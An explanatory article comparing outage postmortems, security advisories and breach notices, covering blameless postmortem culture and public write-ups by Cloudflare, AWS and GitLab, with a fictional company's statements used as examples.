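# Outage Postmortems, Security Advisories and How AI Developers Report Their Failures

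## Outages, breaches and the documents that follow them

After an outage, many cloud and web companies publish a postmortem, a technical account of what broke, why it broke and what they will change. After a breach, the same companies usually publish a short statement with little about causes, often because a law requires them to publish something. AI developers have outages and breaches too, and their models also misbehave in ways that fit neither category well, so they have had to work out how to report all of these failures.

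The two statements below come from an imaginary company, Harbourline, which stores documents for businesses. It publishes the first after an outage.

> On 4 March, from 09:12 to 10:18 UTC, customers could not open or save files. At 09:11 we released a configuration change that doubled the number of connections each web server opens to our main database. The database reached its connection limit within a minute and refused new requests. Automatic monitoring alerted the on-call engineer at 09:15. We wrongly suspected a network fault and spent 40 minutes investigating it before we reversed the change. Our test database has no connection limit, so our tests could not have caught the problem. About 2.3 million requests failed. We lost no data. By 31 March we will give the test database the same limit, and we will release configuration changes to one region at a time.

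Six months later an intruder copies some of its customers' files, and Harbourline publishes this.

> On 2 September we discovered that an unauthorised third party had obtained a limited number of documents. We acted at once to secure our systems and hired outside specialists to investigate. The documents may include names, addresses and bank details. We have no evidence that anyone has misused this information. We have further strengthened our security and are offering affected customers two years of free credit monitoring.

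An engineer at another firm could use the first statement to check her own test database that afternoon, but she would learn almost nothing useful from the second.

Companies don't exaggerate much in either outage postmortems or breach notices. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Google Cloud's report on its June 2025 outage, in which Google explained that a policy record with unintended blank fields had spread to every region within seconds, and that the program reading it had then hit a null pointer (a reference to nothing) and crashed repeatedly. Cirrus, an aircraft manufacturer, gave less detail about how it lost personal, financial and medical records in July 2026. According to AVweb's *Cirrus Reports Data Breach*, the company attributed the loss to "social engineering", which means deceiving people, and didn't explain the cause further. IBTimes UK's *Retailer NEXT Says Cyber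 Incident Involved Limited Data* (2026) reports that the British retailer announced that an incident at an unidentified supplier had exposed limited information, and that it had found no evidence of harm to customers' personal data. Companies often say they found "no evidence" in these statements, but how reliable this finding is depends on how good their logs were and how hard anyone looked, which they seldom disclose.

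### Incident, outage, breach, vulnerability

An incident is an unplanned event that harms a service, its data or its users. An outage is an incident in which a service stops working or works badly, usually with no attacker involved. A breach is an incident in which a person, or software acting without a person directing each step, gains access to systems or data without permission. A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that an attacker could use. A product can have a vulnerability for years without any incident.

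Security specialists use "incident" in a more technical sense. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) gives the definitions that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends. An event is any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt or the installation of an update. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause, so a power failure counts. A cybersecurity incident, in a definition taken from a 2014 federal statute, is anything that, "without lawful authority", puts data or a computer system at actual or imminent risk of exposure, corruption or loss of service, or any actual or threatened violation of the law or of a security policy.

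This definition is wider than the everyday meaning because it includes imminent danger, but narrower because it excludes some failures caused by authorized changes. Harbourline's engineers had the authority to change their own configuration, so the failure in March was an adverse event but, on a plain reading, not a cybersecurity incident, unless the change also broke one of the company's security policies. Nelson and colleagues limit their guidance to cybersecurity-related adverse events. A company that follows it will therefore have procedures for intruders but need separate ones for its own mistakes, which may be part of why the two kinds of failure produce such different documents.

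In practice the categories overlap. Nelson and colleagues give the example of an attacker who uses a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, to flood a service with connection requests until legitimate users cannot reach it. This causes an outage but no breach, because nobody has got in. In another example, an attacker obtains administrative credentials at a software provider and puts its customers' data at risk, though the service may keep working normally. Ransomware can cause an outage and a breach at once, when the attacker locks a company's computers and also copies the files on them. In a further example, the breach causes the outage when an intruder steals credentials from an office network and uses them to shut down industrial machinery.

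In late 2026, the cloud company Acquia had an incident that involved both an outage and an attack. According to DysruptionHub's *Acquia tells customers to replace security keys after cyberattack* (2026), the company had restored its main cloud management tools, but customers still had to replace their security keys and reconnect the services they use to deploy software. Customers in that position have reason to ask for both the engineers' account of the disruption and a statement about what the intruder reached. The company decides which to provide, subject to legal requirements.

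### Who writes each document, and for whom

During an incident, a company posts brief updates on its status page, a web page that shows which of its services are working. Customers read them to decide whether to wait or find a workaround. Someone on the response team usually writes the updates, and in a small team that person has other duties. O'Reilly's *Example Incident State Document* reproduces Google's sample of the internal record that responders keep while they work. In it, one engineer is the incident commander, planning lead and communications lead, with instructions to update the detailed status at least every four hours.

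Once a failure is repaired, the people closest to it write a postmortem. Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines this as a record of what harm an incident did, how responders limited or ended the incident, what its root causes were, and which follow-up actions should prevent a repeat. *Public vs. Private incident postmortems*, from the software company Atlassian, explains that the team delivering the service at fault normally has to produce the document and names one person as its owner. At Google, senior engineers check the draft for completeness, including whether the root-cause analysis went deep enough, and the authors then share it with the company's engineers.

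The first readers of a postmortem are therefore colleagues, and many postmortems never reach anyone else. Atlassian calls public versions "less common" and says companies that publish one usually trim the internal report, with help from marketing or public relations staff on the wording. Atlassian has a commercial reason to recommend publishing, since it sells a status-page product on which customers can post postmortems. Some trimming is necessary because internal reports can contain private or sensitive information, but outside readers cannot tell what was cut, even when the public postmortem is frank and detailed.

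A security advisory is a short notice that names a vulnerability, the affected products, its severity and the fix. The vendor's security staff write it for the administrators who run the product and must decide how quickly to install the fix. Because an advisory describes a flaw, a vendor can issue one even if no attack has taken place.

A breach notice is a statement that the law requires a company to send to people whose data was exposed, or to a regulator. Lawyers commonly draft or approve it. Its readers want to know which of their details were exposed and what to do about it. Cirrus filed notices with several US states, and in Texas it reported that 3,903 people were affected overall, 280 of them in that state.

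The securities filing is for investors. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to report a cybersecurity incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K if they judge it material, generally within four business days of that judgement. The company must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its impact on the business, including its finances. A law firm's summary on JD Supra notes that the final rule focuses more on impact than on the details of the incident, and that the SEC dropped a proposed requirement to report the progress of repairs.

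Harbourline's two statements differ partly because they have different readers. A customer whose bank details have been stolen has little use for a discussion of connection limits, and an investor mainly wants to know what the incident will cost. This explains what a breach notice contains, but not why companies don't publish a second document for engineers after most breaches.

### Site reliability engineering

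Much of the current practice of writing postmortems comes from site reliability engineering (SRE), which applies the methods of software engineering to running large services. Ben Treynor Sloss, who coined the term, joined Google in 2003 to run a "Production Team" of seven engineers, as he recalls in *Introduction*, the first chapter of Google's book on SRE. System administrators had traditionally done such work, much of it by hand. He staffed the team with software engineers, who were inclined to solve with software the problems that others had solved manually, he told Niall Murphy in *In Conversation*. He defines SRE as "what happens when you ask a software engineer to design an operations team". According to Ilmo's summary, *My notes on the SRE book*, the team's duties include managing a service's availability, speed and capacity, monitoring it, managing changes to it and responding to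 emergencies. The editors' preface, which O'Reilly published with the book, credits Treynor Sloss with the view that reliability is the most fundamental feature of any product, because a system is not very useful if nobody can use it. Google now has a completely rewritten second edition, which its *Site Reliability Engineering* page says covers how the practice has changed in the decade since the first, including AI's effect on production systems.

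Postmortems are routine in this discipline. Google advises teams to decide in advance which incidents require one. Its list of common triggers includes user-visible downtime beyond some threshold, any data loss, intervention by the on-call engineer (such as reversing a release), slow resolution, and a monitoring failure. None of the listed triggers mentions an intruder. The method does not exclude breaches, since Google does not present the list as complete and anyone with a stake in an event may ask for a postmortem, but the list was evidently written with broken services in mind.

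### Six questions to ask of any incident report

The six questions below make it possible to compare documents as different as a postmortem and a breach notice. They were written for this reference, and no standards body has endorsed them.

1. What happened, and when?
2. What was the technical cause?
3. How did anyone detect it, and who did?
4. What did the organisation itself get wrong or miss?
5. Who was affected, and how badly?
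6. What will change?

The second and fourth questions are easy to confuse. In Harbourline's outage, the technical cause was a change that pushed a database past its connection limit. Harbourline's mistakes were testing against a database that had no limit and then spending 40 minutes on the wrong theory. A company can answer the second question at length without answering the fourth. The answer to the second question may also include more than one cause. Google's definition allows for several root causes, and Ilmo objects to the term "root cause" itself, arguing that there are only contributing causes.

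Google's specimen postmortem shows what a complete report looks like, using a fictional incident in which a search service for Shakespeare's works fails after a new sonnet is discovered. The service was down for 66 minutes and lost an estimated 1.21 billion queries, with no effect on revenue (O'Reilly's *Example Postmortem*). It leaked a little of a limited resource whenever a search failed on a word missing from its index, which did no noticeable harm until huge numbers of people searched for a word that Shakespeare had never used before. The later part, in Google's *Example Postmortem*, records that automatic monitoring quickly raised the alarm. Under "what went wrong", the engineers admit that they were out of practice at handling a cascading failure, in which each overloaded part pushes its load onto the next. Under "where we got lucky", they note that a mailing list of enthusiasts happened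 to have a copy of the sonnet. The action items, which are the specific changes promised afterwards, each have a named owner and a status.

They can be this candid partly because the document is "blameless", meaning it is written on the assumption that everyone involved acted in good faith given what they knew.

AVweb's report on the Cirrus breach gives much less detailed answers. It includes the date, 17 July 2026, the number of people affected and the types of data, from Social Security numbers to medical records. But Cirrus had not said publicly whether those people were aircraft owners, employees or others, so even the fifth question is only partly answered. The only cause given is deception, and the report does not mention how Cirrus discovered the breach or any mistake by the company. On the sixth question, Cirrus said it had taken steps to strengthen its security practices but did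 not name any.

This comparison is too harsh on Cirrus. Google wrote its example to teach engineers, and the service it describes has no real customers and no risk of a lawsuit. The example is an internal document of the kind that companies trim before publishing. The checklist also favours postmortems, because engineers' templates already have fields for most of its questions. A breach notice that leaves three questions blank may still comply fully with the law.

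The delay between discovery and publication is also worth recording for every case, though it can be hard to establish. Cirrus notified state attorneys general on 10 November, 116 days after the incident, but AVweb gives no date for the discovery, so the delay could be anything up to 116 days. Securities filings leave a similar gap. The SEC gives companies four business days to file after they decide that an incident is material. They must decide "without unreasonable delay", but the SEC sets no fixed number of days for this. Engineers also measure the time before discovery. The Google engineer Ramon Medrano Llama (2022) wants postmortems to let a company work out its mean time to detection across many outages, which requires knowing when each fault began and when somebody noticed it.

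The other fact is whether the first to speak was the company or an outsider, such as a customer, a journalist, a security researcher or the attacker. A company that speaks first has some control over what the public hears and when. If an outsider speaks first, the company is often answering someone else's account and may disclose more than it had planned. Filings make this a little harder to judge. AVweb's report on Cirrus relied on disclosures that another site, Claim Depot, had reviewed, but Cirrus had made those disclosures itself, so judging by that report, the company spoke first.

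## What "blameless" means and what it does not promise

Software engineers took the idea of the blameless postmortem from fields where a mistake can kill people. Google traces it to health care and avionics. Safety researchers in those fields use the term "just culture" for an organisation that tries to learn from errors while still holding people accountable for them.

Dekker (2008) writes in *Just culture* that managers and regulators want to know everything that happened but can't accept all of it. If they punish people for what they report, people will report less next time. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, proposes not punishing staff for actions in keeping with their experience and training, while refusing to tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts. Dekker thinks a rule like this settles little, because somebody still has to decide whether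 an act was grossly negligent. He argues that who decides matters more than how the rule is worded.

The two industries have not followed the principle consistently. In 2006 a nurse in Wisconsin accidentally gave a 16-year-old in labour an epidural painkiller instead of penicillin through a vein, and the girl died. The nurse lost her job, and prosecutors charged her with a crime punishable by up to six years in jail.

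John Allspaw, of the online marketplace Etsy, applied just culture to software outages in a 2012 essay. Google cited him in its 2016 book on SRE and called blameless postmortems a tenet of the discipline. The label is a little unfortunate because it sounds like a "no-blame" culture, which aviation guidance quoted by Dekker calls "neither feasible nor desirable".

### What a blameless account contains

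Allspaw wants engineers to give a detailed account, without fear of punishment, of what they did and when, what effects they saw, what they expected and assumed, and how they understood the order of events. A blameless postmortem therefore includes people's actions. Google admits that such a postmortem is hard to write because the format clearly identifies the steps that led to the incident.

Suppose an early draft of Harbourline's outage postmortem contained this sentence:

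> The on-call engineer wasted 40 minutes on the network because he didn't bother to check the database.

A blameless version might read:

> The alert reported failed requests but not the number of database connections, so the on-call engineer spent 40 minutes investigating the network first.

The second sentence still includes the delay and the wrong theory. It also gives the company something to change, namely the alert.

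Google's triggers for a postmortem, such as downtime or data loss, are equally impersonal, and its suggested review questions don't require anyone to decide who was at fault. Reviewers check whether the authors collected the key data, assessed the impact completely, traced the root cause deeply enough, chose an appropriate action plan with sensible priorities for the repairs, and shared the outcome with the people it concerns.

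### The argument and its evidence

Allspaw argues that an engineer who expects a reprimand leaves out details. Managers then know less about how people do the work, and colleagues don't learn about latent conditions, which are weaknesses in a system that go unnoticed until something triggers them. The weaknesses remain, another engineer runs into one, and the company punishes that engineer too. Trust falls further and people say even less. Google adds that a company can fix systems and processes but can't "fix" people. If this is right, a company that wants fewer failures has to make it safe to give an honest account.

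The best evidence that punishment silences people comes from aviation. Dekker cites a report that incident reporting fell by 50% after the prosecution of Dutch air traffic controllers over a near miss. In New Zealand, prosecutors obtained the cockpit voice recording from a 1995 crash that killed four people and used it in a manslaughter case against the pilots. Other pilots soon began disabling their recorders. Dekker also quotes an opposing view from the editor of *Aviation Week and Space Technology*, who supported criminal charges against maintenance workers after the 1996 ValuJet crash killed 110 people. The editor argued that people need some fear of prosecution to do their jobs properly. Dekker replies that threats of prosecution deter people from reporting errors but don't stop them from making errors.

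These cases support the claim, but they involve criminal charges, while most engineers who cause an outage risk a bad performance review or, at worst, losing their job. Software companies also depend less on engineers' honesty, since their systems usually log who changed what and when, which makes a release hard to hide. But the logs don't record why the release seemed safe at the time, and only the engineer can explain that.

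Etsy (2016) gives an example, adapted from real debriefing notes, of how much this can matter. An engineer who caused a nine-minute outage told the meeting that he hadn't been paying attention, and apologised. His colleagues were ready to record "engineer error", but the facilitator asked him to go through the release step by step. He had asked two colleagues to review the code, waited for the automatic tests to finish and checked the results page, where he remembered seeing zero failures. Eight tests had failed, but the page used a small italic font with slashed zeros. When he put it on the meeting-room screen, most people there also read the 8 as a 0.

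This supports the claim about latent conditions, because anyone at Etsy could have misread that page. It also complicates Allspaw's account of why such conditions stay hidden. The engineer blamed himself freely and concealed nothing, but the explanation would still have been lost if the facilitator had accepted his apology. Safety from punishment may be necessary for finding these conditions, but someone also has to ask good questions.

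Dekker describes a medical case in which the silence is harder to explain. An anaesthetist reached into a drawer for a drug that reverses paralysis and took out the paralysing drug, whose vial had the same yellow label and cap. The patient was not harmed. When he told his colleagues, he found that they had made the same mistake and knew the danger, but none had spoken up.

The claim that companies can fix systems but not people is the weakest part of the argument if taken literally, because people learn and companies train them. In a later workbook, Google says more cautiously that changing human behaviour is generally less reliable than changing automated systems and processes. Its example is a program that erased the disks of servers due for retirement. After a partial failure, an engineer ran it again when the list of machines to erase was already empty. The software treated the empty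 list as no limit and within minutes erased every server of that type worldwide. Google wrote a deliberately bad postmortem of this incident for teaching, whose proposed repairs include "make humans less error-prone". Its engineers actually spent several weeks auditing the automation and adding checks, which Google says greatly reduced the extent of a similar incident three years later.

That is one success at one company. Google also makes the much broader claim that it "weathers fewer outages" because of its continued investment in postmortems. This is plausible, but Google offers no figures for it, and nobody outside the company can check it. The workbook makes a similar claim based on the company's experience. Google has stored thousands of postmortems dating back to 2009 and has tools that chart the number, length and detection time of incidents. Even if these records showed fewer incidents,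 the drop would be hard to attribute to postmortems, because Google was improving its software in many other ways over the same years.

### Accountability and the urge to blame

Managers often object that nobody answers for anything under this system. Allspaw replies that engineers remain "very much on the hook", because they have to explain their error to colleagues and help design the repairs. He says that engineers who feel safe are keen to do this. Dekker similarly distinguishes accountability that looks backward, to punish someone, from accountability that looks forward, to decide what needs changing and who must change it.

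At Google, an engineer who causes an outage may even be rewarded. At a company-wide meeting in 2014, one engineer described a release that had brought down a critical service for four minutes. He had reversed it immediately, and colleagues gave him two small cash bonuses for his quick response. Thousands of staff also applauded him, which showed everyone else that admitting to an outage was safe.

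This reply works well for honest mistakes and less well for people who ignore rules they know. Robert Wachter, who interviewed Dekker for PSNet's *In Conversation With… Sidney Dekker, MA, MSc, PhD* (2013), asked about surgeons who reject safety checklists and staff who keep "forgetting" to clean their hands. Dekker accepted that some people suit a job less well than others, but he wanted hospitals to punish people only as an absolute last resort, after ruling out every reasonable explanation in the system. Otherwise, he said, managers could put up washbasins, remind everyone of the rules and consider their duty done. Wachter pointed out that staff could also abuse the principle of looking to the system first, since no system is perfect. Dekker suggested looking at how medical schools produce such attitudes, which is reasonable but gives a hospital no way to deal with the surgeon it already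 employs.

The Friday Deploy's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?* offers a more practical test. The system probably needs fixing if many people make the same mistake, while the problem probably lies with the person if one person repeatedly causes incidents. An engineer who overrides three warnings looks reckless, unless every example in the company's documentation includes the setting that turns the warnings off. Someone still has to apply the test, so Dekker's question about who judges remains. He told Wachter about a study of American hospitals by Terry von Thaden, in which doctors typically considered the outcomes of just-culture procedures fair and nurses typically considered them unfair. He recommends including people from different levels of the hierarchy in the decision.

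Some practitioners doubt that anyone can be blameless. J. Paul Reed, in TechBeacon's *Blameless postmortems don't work. Here's what does*, argues that people blame one another to relieve discomfort and that good teams are only "blame aware", meaning they notice the urge, let people express it and then return to the incident. His evidence that blaming is an ingrained instinct is thin, as it comes mainly from a talk by the researcher Brené Brown. His experience of companies is more persuasive. At one, a senior vice president held weekly meetings where his managers had to explain outages and "take responsibility". The managers competed to blame each other, and their teams' postmortems also turned to blame.

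The disagreement is partly about words. Allspaw also accepted that hindsight distorts judgement and that people tend to attribute others' mistakes to character when circumstances were responsible. *The Blameless Postmortem*, by PagerDuty, which sells incident-response software, uses both terms. It suggests asking "what" and "how" instead of "who" and "why", because "why did you do that?" invites people to defend themselves. The difference matters more to readers of a finished report. A company may call its process blameless in good faith while its engineers still choose their words carefully, so the label alone can't show how candid they were.

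### When somebody meant harm

After a breach, a postmortem can't assume the attacker acted in good faith, but it can still assume that everyone on the company's side did, as Google's own security engineers do. In *Recovery and Aftermath*, a chapter of Google's 2020 book on security, Perry, O'Connor and colleagues refer readers to the blameless method and add questions for attacks. These include which tests or audits should have found the weakness earlier, whether the expected alarm detected the intruder, how well the company had protected important data, and which normal procedures staff bypassed during the response.

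Google's engineers invented an example in which 70% of a company's employees give their passwords to an attacker who sends them deceptive messages. The attacker reads the company's email and leaks some of it to the press. Punishing that many employees would be absurd, and the proposed postmortem instead recommends two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), a single sign-on system, and teaching staff about such messages. The teaching is an attempt to change people, so even Google's engineers don't rely on systems alone.

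An insider who steals data or sabotages a service is a harder case. Eurocontrol's version of just culture excludes destructive acts from protection, and few people would want a company to promise otherwise. But investigators may not know at first whether an employee made a mistake, lost a password or acted on purpose. Until they know, they can't honestly tell everyone that the company assumes good faith, and innocent staff have reason to be careful about what they say. Once they have identified a culprit, the company can still write a useful account of the rest of the incident, including why one person's access was enough to do the damage and why nobody noticed sooner. A reader commenting below the Friday Deploy article similarly calls malicious intent an exception, but adds that there are often systemic problems behind it too.

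### Blameless and public are different things

"Blameless" describes how people write a report and "public" describes who may read it, so companies can have either without the other. Google's 2016 chapter is about sharing postmortems inside the company, where employees even discuss old ones in reading clubs. The later workbook recommends making postmortems available to all employees by default and sharing them as widely as possible, "perhaps even with your customers". *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made* describes how staff email their colleagues about their own errors so that nobody repeats them, but customers don't receive these emails.

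A company can also publish an explanation that blames someone, as xAI did when it blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI for an unwanted instruction to its chatbot. Leaving out names doesn't make a statement blameless either. Harbourline's breach notice contains no accusation against an employee, but only because it leaves out how the company let the intruder in.

Publishing a blameless report usually takes more than removing passwords and customer names. In slides for the SRE MUC Meetup (2023), a Google engineer distinguishes three groups of readers: the team, which wants causes and repairs; the wider company, which wants lessons about risk; and customers, who mainly want a reason to trust the company again. Customers don't know its internal systems, so they typically need a differently structured document. An attack is another reason to restrict access, at least for a time. Perry and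 colleagues tell responders to keep their notes where the attacker can't read them, because an attacker who still has access to the system could use them to avoid the repairs.

Protecting people who report errors can also keep information from the people those errors harmed. Dekker warns that rules which keep incident reports from prosecutors may also keep them from patients and their families, including those who want an explanation rather than revenge. Similarly, customers whose data an intruder has copied may receive only a breach notice, while the company keeps a frank and complete postmortem on its internal network.

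## The public outage postmortem

On 18 November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare took thousands of websites and apps fully or partly offline. They included ChatGPT, Claude, Spotify, Uber and X (Gergely, *The Pulse*). Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, where it stores copies of pages and blocks malicious traffic. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, published a postmortem that evening (Krebs on Security, 2025). The postmortem, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), gives enough detail for an outside engineer to trace the failure from a database setting to the line of code that crashed.

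### From a database permission to a crash

Cloudflare's Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to estimate how likely each web page request is to come from a program rather than a person. The model bases this estimate on "features", which are individual traits of the request. Cloudflare keeps the list of features in a file. Because operators of malicious bots change tactics quickly, it regenerates the file every five minutes and sends it to every machine in its network.

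A database query produces the file. Users query tables in a database called "default", but the data sits in underlying tables in another database, "r0". Until that day, a user who asked for a list of a table's columns saw only the ones in "default". At 11:05 UTC Cloudflare's engineers released a change that let users see the ones in "r0" too. Queries had all run under a shared system account, and the engineers wanted each one to run under the account of the user who made it, so that one user's bad query wouldn't affect everyone else.

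The query that generated the feature file looked up a table's columns by the table's name without specifying a database, so it now returned columns from both databases and filled the file with duplicates. Cloudflare's proxy, the program that handles each request, set aside memory for at most 200 features, well above the 60 or so in use. The new file exceeded that limit. The code that loaded it didn't handle the resulting error, so the proxy crashed and visitors saw an error page.

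This explanation has a small gap. Doubling 60 features gives 120, which is still under the limit. Prince writes that the number of rows "more than" doubled and that the file held over 200 features, but he doesn't say what caused the rest of the increase.

Some customers were still on an older version of the proxy, which didn't crash. It gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that used the scores to block bots also blocked real people.

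### The wrong suspicion and the recovery

Cloudflare was updating its database cluster gradually, and only the updated parts produced a bad file. Every five minutes the network might receive a good file or a bad one, so it kept recovering and failing again, which Prince calls very unusual for an internal error. Cloudflare's status page also went down, even though it runs entirely on other companies' infrastructure. This was a coincidence, but it led some engineers to suspect an attack on both the network and the status page. In their chat room, they wondered whether it was another in a recent run of flooding attacks from the Aisuru botnet.

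Cloudflare's engineers began with Workers KV, a storage service that other Cloudflare products depend on, because its errors were the first symptom they noticed. At 13:05 they put in a bypass for it and for a login product, which reduced the damage. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the trigger. They stopped producing new files at 14:24 and had sent an older, good file to the whole network by 14:30, when most traffic started flowing again. A backlog of customers trying to log in then overwhelmed Cloudflare's dashboard until about 15:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

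In a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025 post mortem* (2025), a reader asked why the repair took so long. Prince replied that after the engineers found the cause, they had no way to insert a good file into the queue, and that they then had to restart processes on many machines. The postmortem describes the insertion and the restarts but doesn't mention that the engineers had lacked a way to insert the file.

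### Cloudflare's answers to the six questions

Prince answers the questions about events and technical cause thoroughly. He gives a timeline to the minute, though it puts the first errors at 11:28 and he writes in the text that the failures started at 11:20. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services from outside, puts the start at about 11:30. An automated test caught the problem quickly, at 11:31, and staff began investigating a minute later.

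Prince is also open about what Cloudflare got wrong, including the false theory about an attack and the old assumption built into the query. But he doesn't mention that Cloudflare's own security controls kept staff from the tools they needed to fix the problem. The company admitted this a month later in *Code Orange* (2025), its plan for preventing similar outages. Prince finished writing within hours of the recovery, so he may not have known this or realised how much it mattered.

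He lists the affected products one by one but doesn't say how many customers were affected or how many requests failed. One Hacker News reader multiplied the peak rate in the postmortem's chart by two hours and got about 187 billion errors, which is only a rough guess.

The promised changes are the weakest part of the postmortem. Prince lists four, such as checking Cloudflare's own configuration files as strictly as files from users, and gives none of them an owner or a deadline. Several Hacker News readers noticed that the list didn't include releasing configuration changes gradually, so that a bad file would break only a few machines before it reached the rest. On 5 December another configuration change reached every server within seconds and broke sites carrying about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic for 25 minutes. Cloudflare (2025) then wrote that it hadn't finished the changes it had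 been planning to stop a single update from doing such widespread damage. Two weeks later it called gradual releases the most important part of its plan and set a deadline of the end of March 2026. It reported that the work was complete in spring 2026, apparently a few weeks late.

Most large companies take longer to publish. Prince had been on the engineers' video call for nearly the whole outage. That evening in Lisbon, he wrote the introduction and conclusion, and a former chief technology officer wrote the technical middle. They put questions to the engineers in a shared document, such as how a permission change could alter a query's results, and the engineers answered them. The chief legal officer was in the room and made the statement clearer with edits, although lawyers often get the blame for vague statements.

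### Amazon's summary and GitLab's open notebook

A month earlier, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, had a longer failure in its Northern Virginia region, us-east-1. AWS explained the failure in an unsigned document, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). DynamoDB is a database service that many other Amazon services rely on. Computers find it through DNS, the system that translates names into numeric addresses, and Amazon uses three copies of a program called the DNS Enactor to keep its addresses up to date. On 19 October, one copy was running unusually slowly. It checked that its list of addresses was newer than the one in use, but before it applied the list, a second copy installed a much newer one. The slow copy then overwrote the newer list with its old one. The second copy deleted the old list as out of date, which left DynamoDB with no addresses,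 and the software couldn't repair this without human help.

Amazon restored the addresses in just over two and a half hours, but the failure had spread to other services, and the outage lasted more than 14 hours. Gergely calls the summary high-level, which seems unfair to its account of the mechanism, but he is right that Amazon never explained why the first Enactor was slow. Amazon also wrote almost nothing about what its engineers believed during the 50 minutes before they identified DNS as the source. It did admit that they had no established procedure for recovering the system that manages Amazon's servers, which had become too congested to catch up with its work. Amazon published the summary three days after the outage, and Gergely considers even that fast for the company.

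GitLab, which hosts software projects, went much further after one of its engineers deleted its main database. Its *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) recounts how he was trying to copy data from the main server to a standby when the copying program appeared to hang. It was waiting silently, as it normally does, but GitLab's instructions didn't mention this. He decided to clear the standby's files and try again, but ran the command on the main server by mistake. It had deleted about 300 GB by the time he stopped it.

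The engineers then looked for the daily backups and found an empty folder. The backup program had been failing because it was the wrong version for the database, and the receiving mail server had rejected the emails that should have warned staff. GitLab recovered because an engineer happened to have copied the database for testing about six hours earlier. The site was down for around 18 hours, and changes to at least 5,000 projects were permanently lost. GitLab wrote in its postmortem that nobody had tested the backups because nobody was responsible for doing so.

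GitLab streamed the recovery live on YouTube, to a peak audience of about 5,000, and published the engineers' working notes. Shea, a GitLab employee, recalls in a slide deck that the chief executive, Sid Sijbrandij, decided to post a link to the notes on Twitter. GitLab published the postmortem ten days after the outage. It listed repairs by number, and most of the numbers referred to tasks in GitLab's own tracking system.

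The engineer had put his name in the working notes and was happy for it to be public. When Sijbrandij suggested removing it, the engineer argued that leaving it in was more transparent, but then agreed to the removal, according to Increment, a magazine that interviewed Sijbrandij. GitLab decided to remove names in future because other engineers might feel differently. The template for GitLab's *Incident review for 2022-11-30* (2022) suggests using roles such as "engineer on-call" instead.

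### Why companies publish

Customers already know about outages like these. Cloudflare couldn't have kept its failure quiet, because its error page showed visitors that the fault was in Cloudflare's network. A website owner whose shop had been closed for three hours wanted to know whether it would happen again, and a good explanation may persuade such a customer to stay.

Companies sometimes owe paying customers a confidential postmortem under their contracts, and once they have to write that, a public version takes less work. On its page of post-event summaries, Amazon Web Services (AWS) also promises to publish a summary whenever an issue has "broad and significant customer impact" and meets one of several further conditions, such as a total power failure.

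Another audience is engineers at other companies, some of whom choose suppliers or look for jobs. Subscribers to a mailing list about outages discussed how quickly Cloudflare had written up a failure in June 2022, and one wished every network provider would do the same (Bulk, 2022, *CloudFlare degraded*). Amazon's summary prompted discussions about whether to spread systems over several regions or leave the public cloud, according to InfoQ (2025), so these readers don't always draw the conclusion the company would like. Sijbrandij told Increment that GitLab's openness had made developers sympathetic because they could see how the mistake happened. He added that transparency is easier when your customers are developers, which probably explains a lot about which companies publish.

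People also guess at what a postmortem leaves unexplained. Prince wrote in his second paragraph that no attack had caused the outage. Many readers would otherwise have assumed one, because his is a security company and its own engineers had suspected an attack. He didn't explain why the status page had failed, and readers on Hacker News soon suggested that traffic had overloaded Amazon's network, which they believed hosted the page. Prince told them he didn't know the cause but also suspected a surge in visitors.

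Every detail a company publishes about an outage gives critics something to use. Hacker News readers spent much of their discussion on the one line of code that Prince had shown them. Entropic Thoughts' *Questions for Cloudflare* criticized the company for overlooking missing feedback paths in its system, which the author said had taken him 20 minutes to find. Many of his readers accused him of hindsight. Surfing Complexity's *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* (2025) argues instead that engineers should think more highly of companies that give more detail. That would give companies a better reason to be candid, because at present a vague report often attracts less criticism than a good one.

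### The case against taking them at face value

Adaptive Capacity Labs, a firm that advises companies on learning from incidents, argues in *What makes public posts about incidents different from analysis write-ups* that the main purpose of public posts is to restore confidence. A company has to convince readers that it understands the incident and is fixing it, which takes much less detail than teaching an engineer how the system fails. The firm considers this reasonable for a business but warns engineers not to assume that insiders would describe the incident the same way.

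It also argues that companies cherry-pick the incidents they write about, usually severe or well-known ones. Amazon lists only 18 summaries from April 2011 to October 2025, very few for a company of its size. But "cherry-pick" suggests choosing flattering cases, and Amazon's conditions for publishing select its worst incidents. Cloudflare also publishes postmortems of smaller problems, including a faulty routing policy at its Miami data centre in January 2026, and has written up some security incidents at similar length. Outsiders don't know how many incidents either company had, so they can't work out how often each kind of failure happens by counting the causes in public reports.

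The firm's third complaint is that public reports very rarely link to earlier ones, because a repeat failure would undermine the promise that the company has learned its lesson. Amazon's summary, for example, doesn't mention an earlier DynamoDB disruption in the same region in September 2015. GitLab, by contrast, acknowledged earlier trouble with its reliance on a single main database. Cloudflare's December report has a section on the November outage and concedes that the unfinished changes would have helped. The November outage was hard to leave out only 17 days later, when customers would have made the connection themselves, but Cloudflare could have been far vaguer.

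### What the internal version contains

According to Adaptive Capacity Labs, internal reports name their authors, who explain what data they collected and how they analysed it. The reports record how many people or which teams responded and when each joined or left. They also cover the theories responders considered, the options they had, the risks they weighed and what made the work difficult. They link to internal dashboards, diagrams and instructions, which outsiders couldn't open and an attacker might find useful.

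Cloudflare published more detail than most companies do, including a screenshot of its engineers' chat. But Prince didn't say how many people were working on the problem, what finally led them to the feature file or which other fixes they considered. He showed the faulty code without explaining why its author had thought it was safe. Surfing Complexity calls this omission unfortunate because readers who don't know the reason tend to assume the programmer was careless.

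Internal reports aren't always better, though. Adaptive Capacity Labs finds that some teams write theirs mainly to show managers that they are doing something about the incident. Those reports are mostly action items, with little about what happened or how it looked to the people involved.

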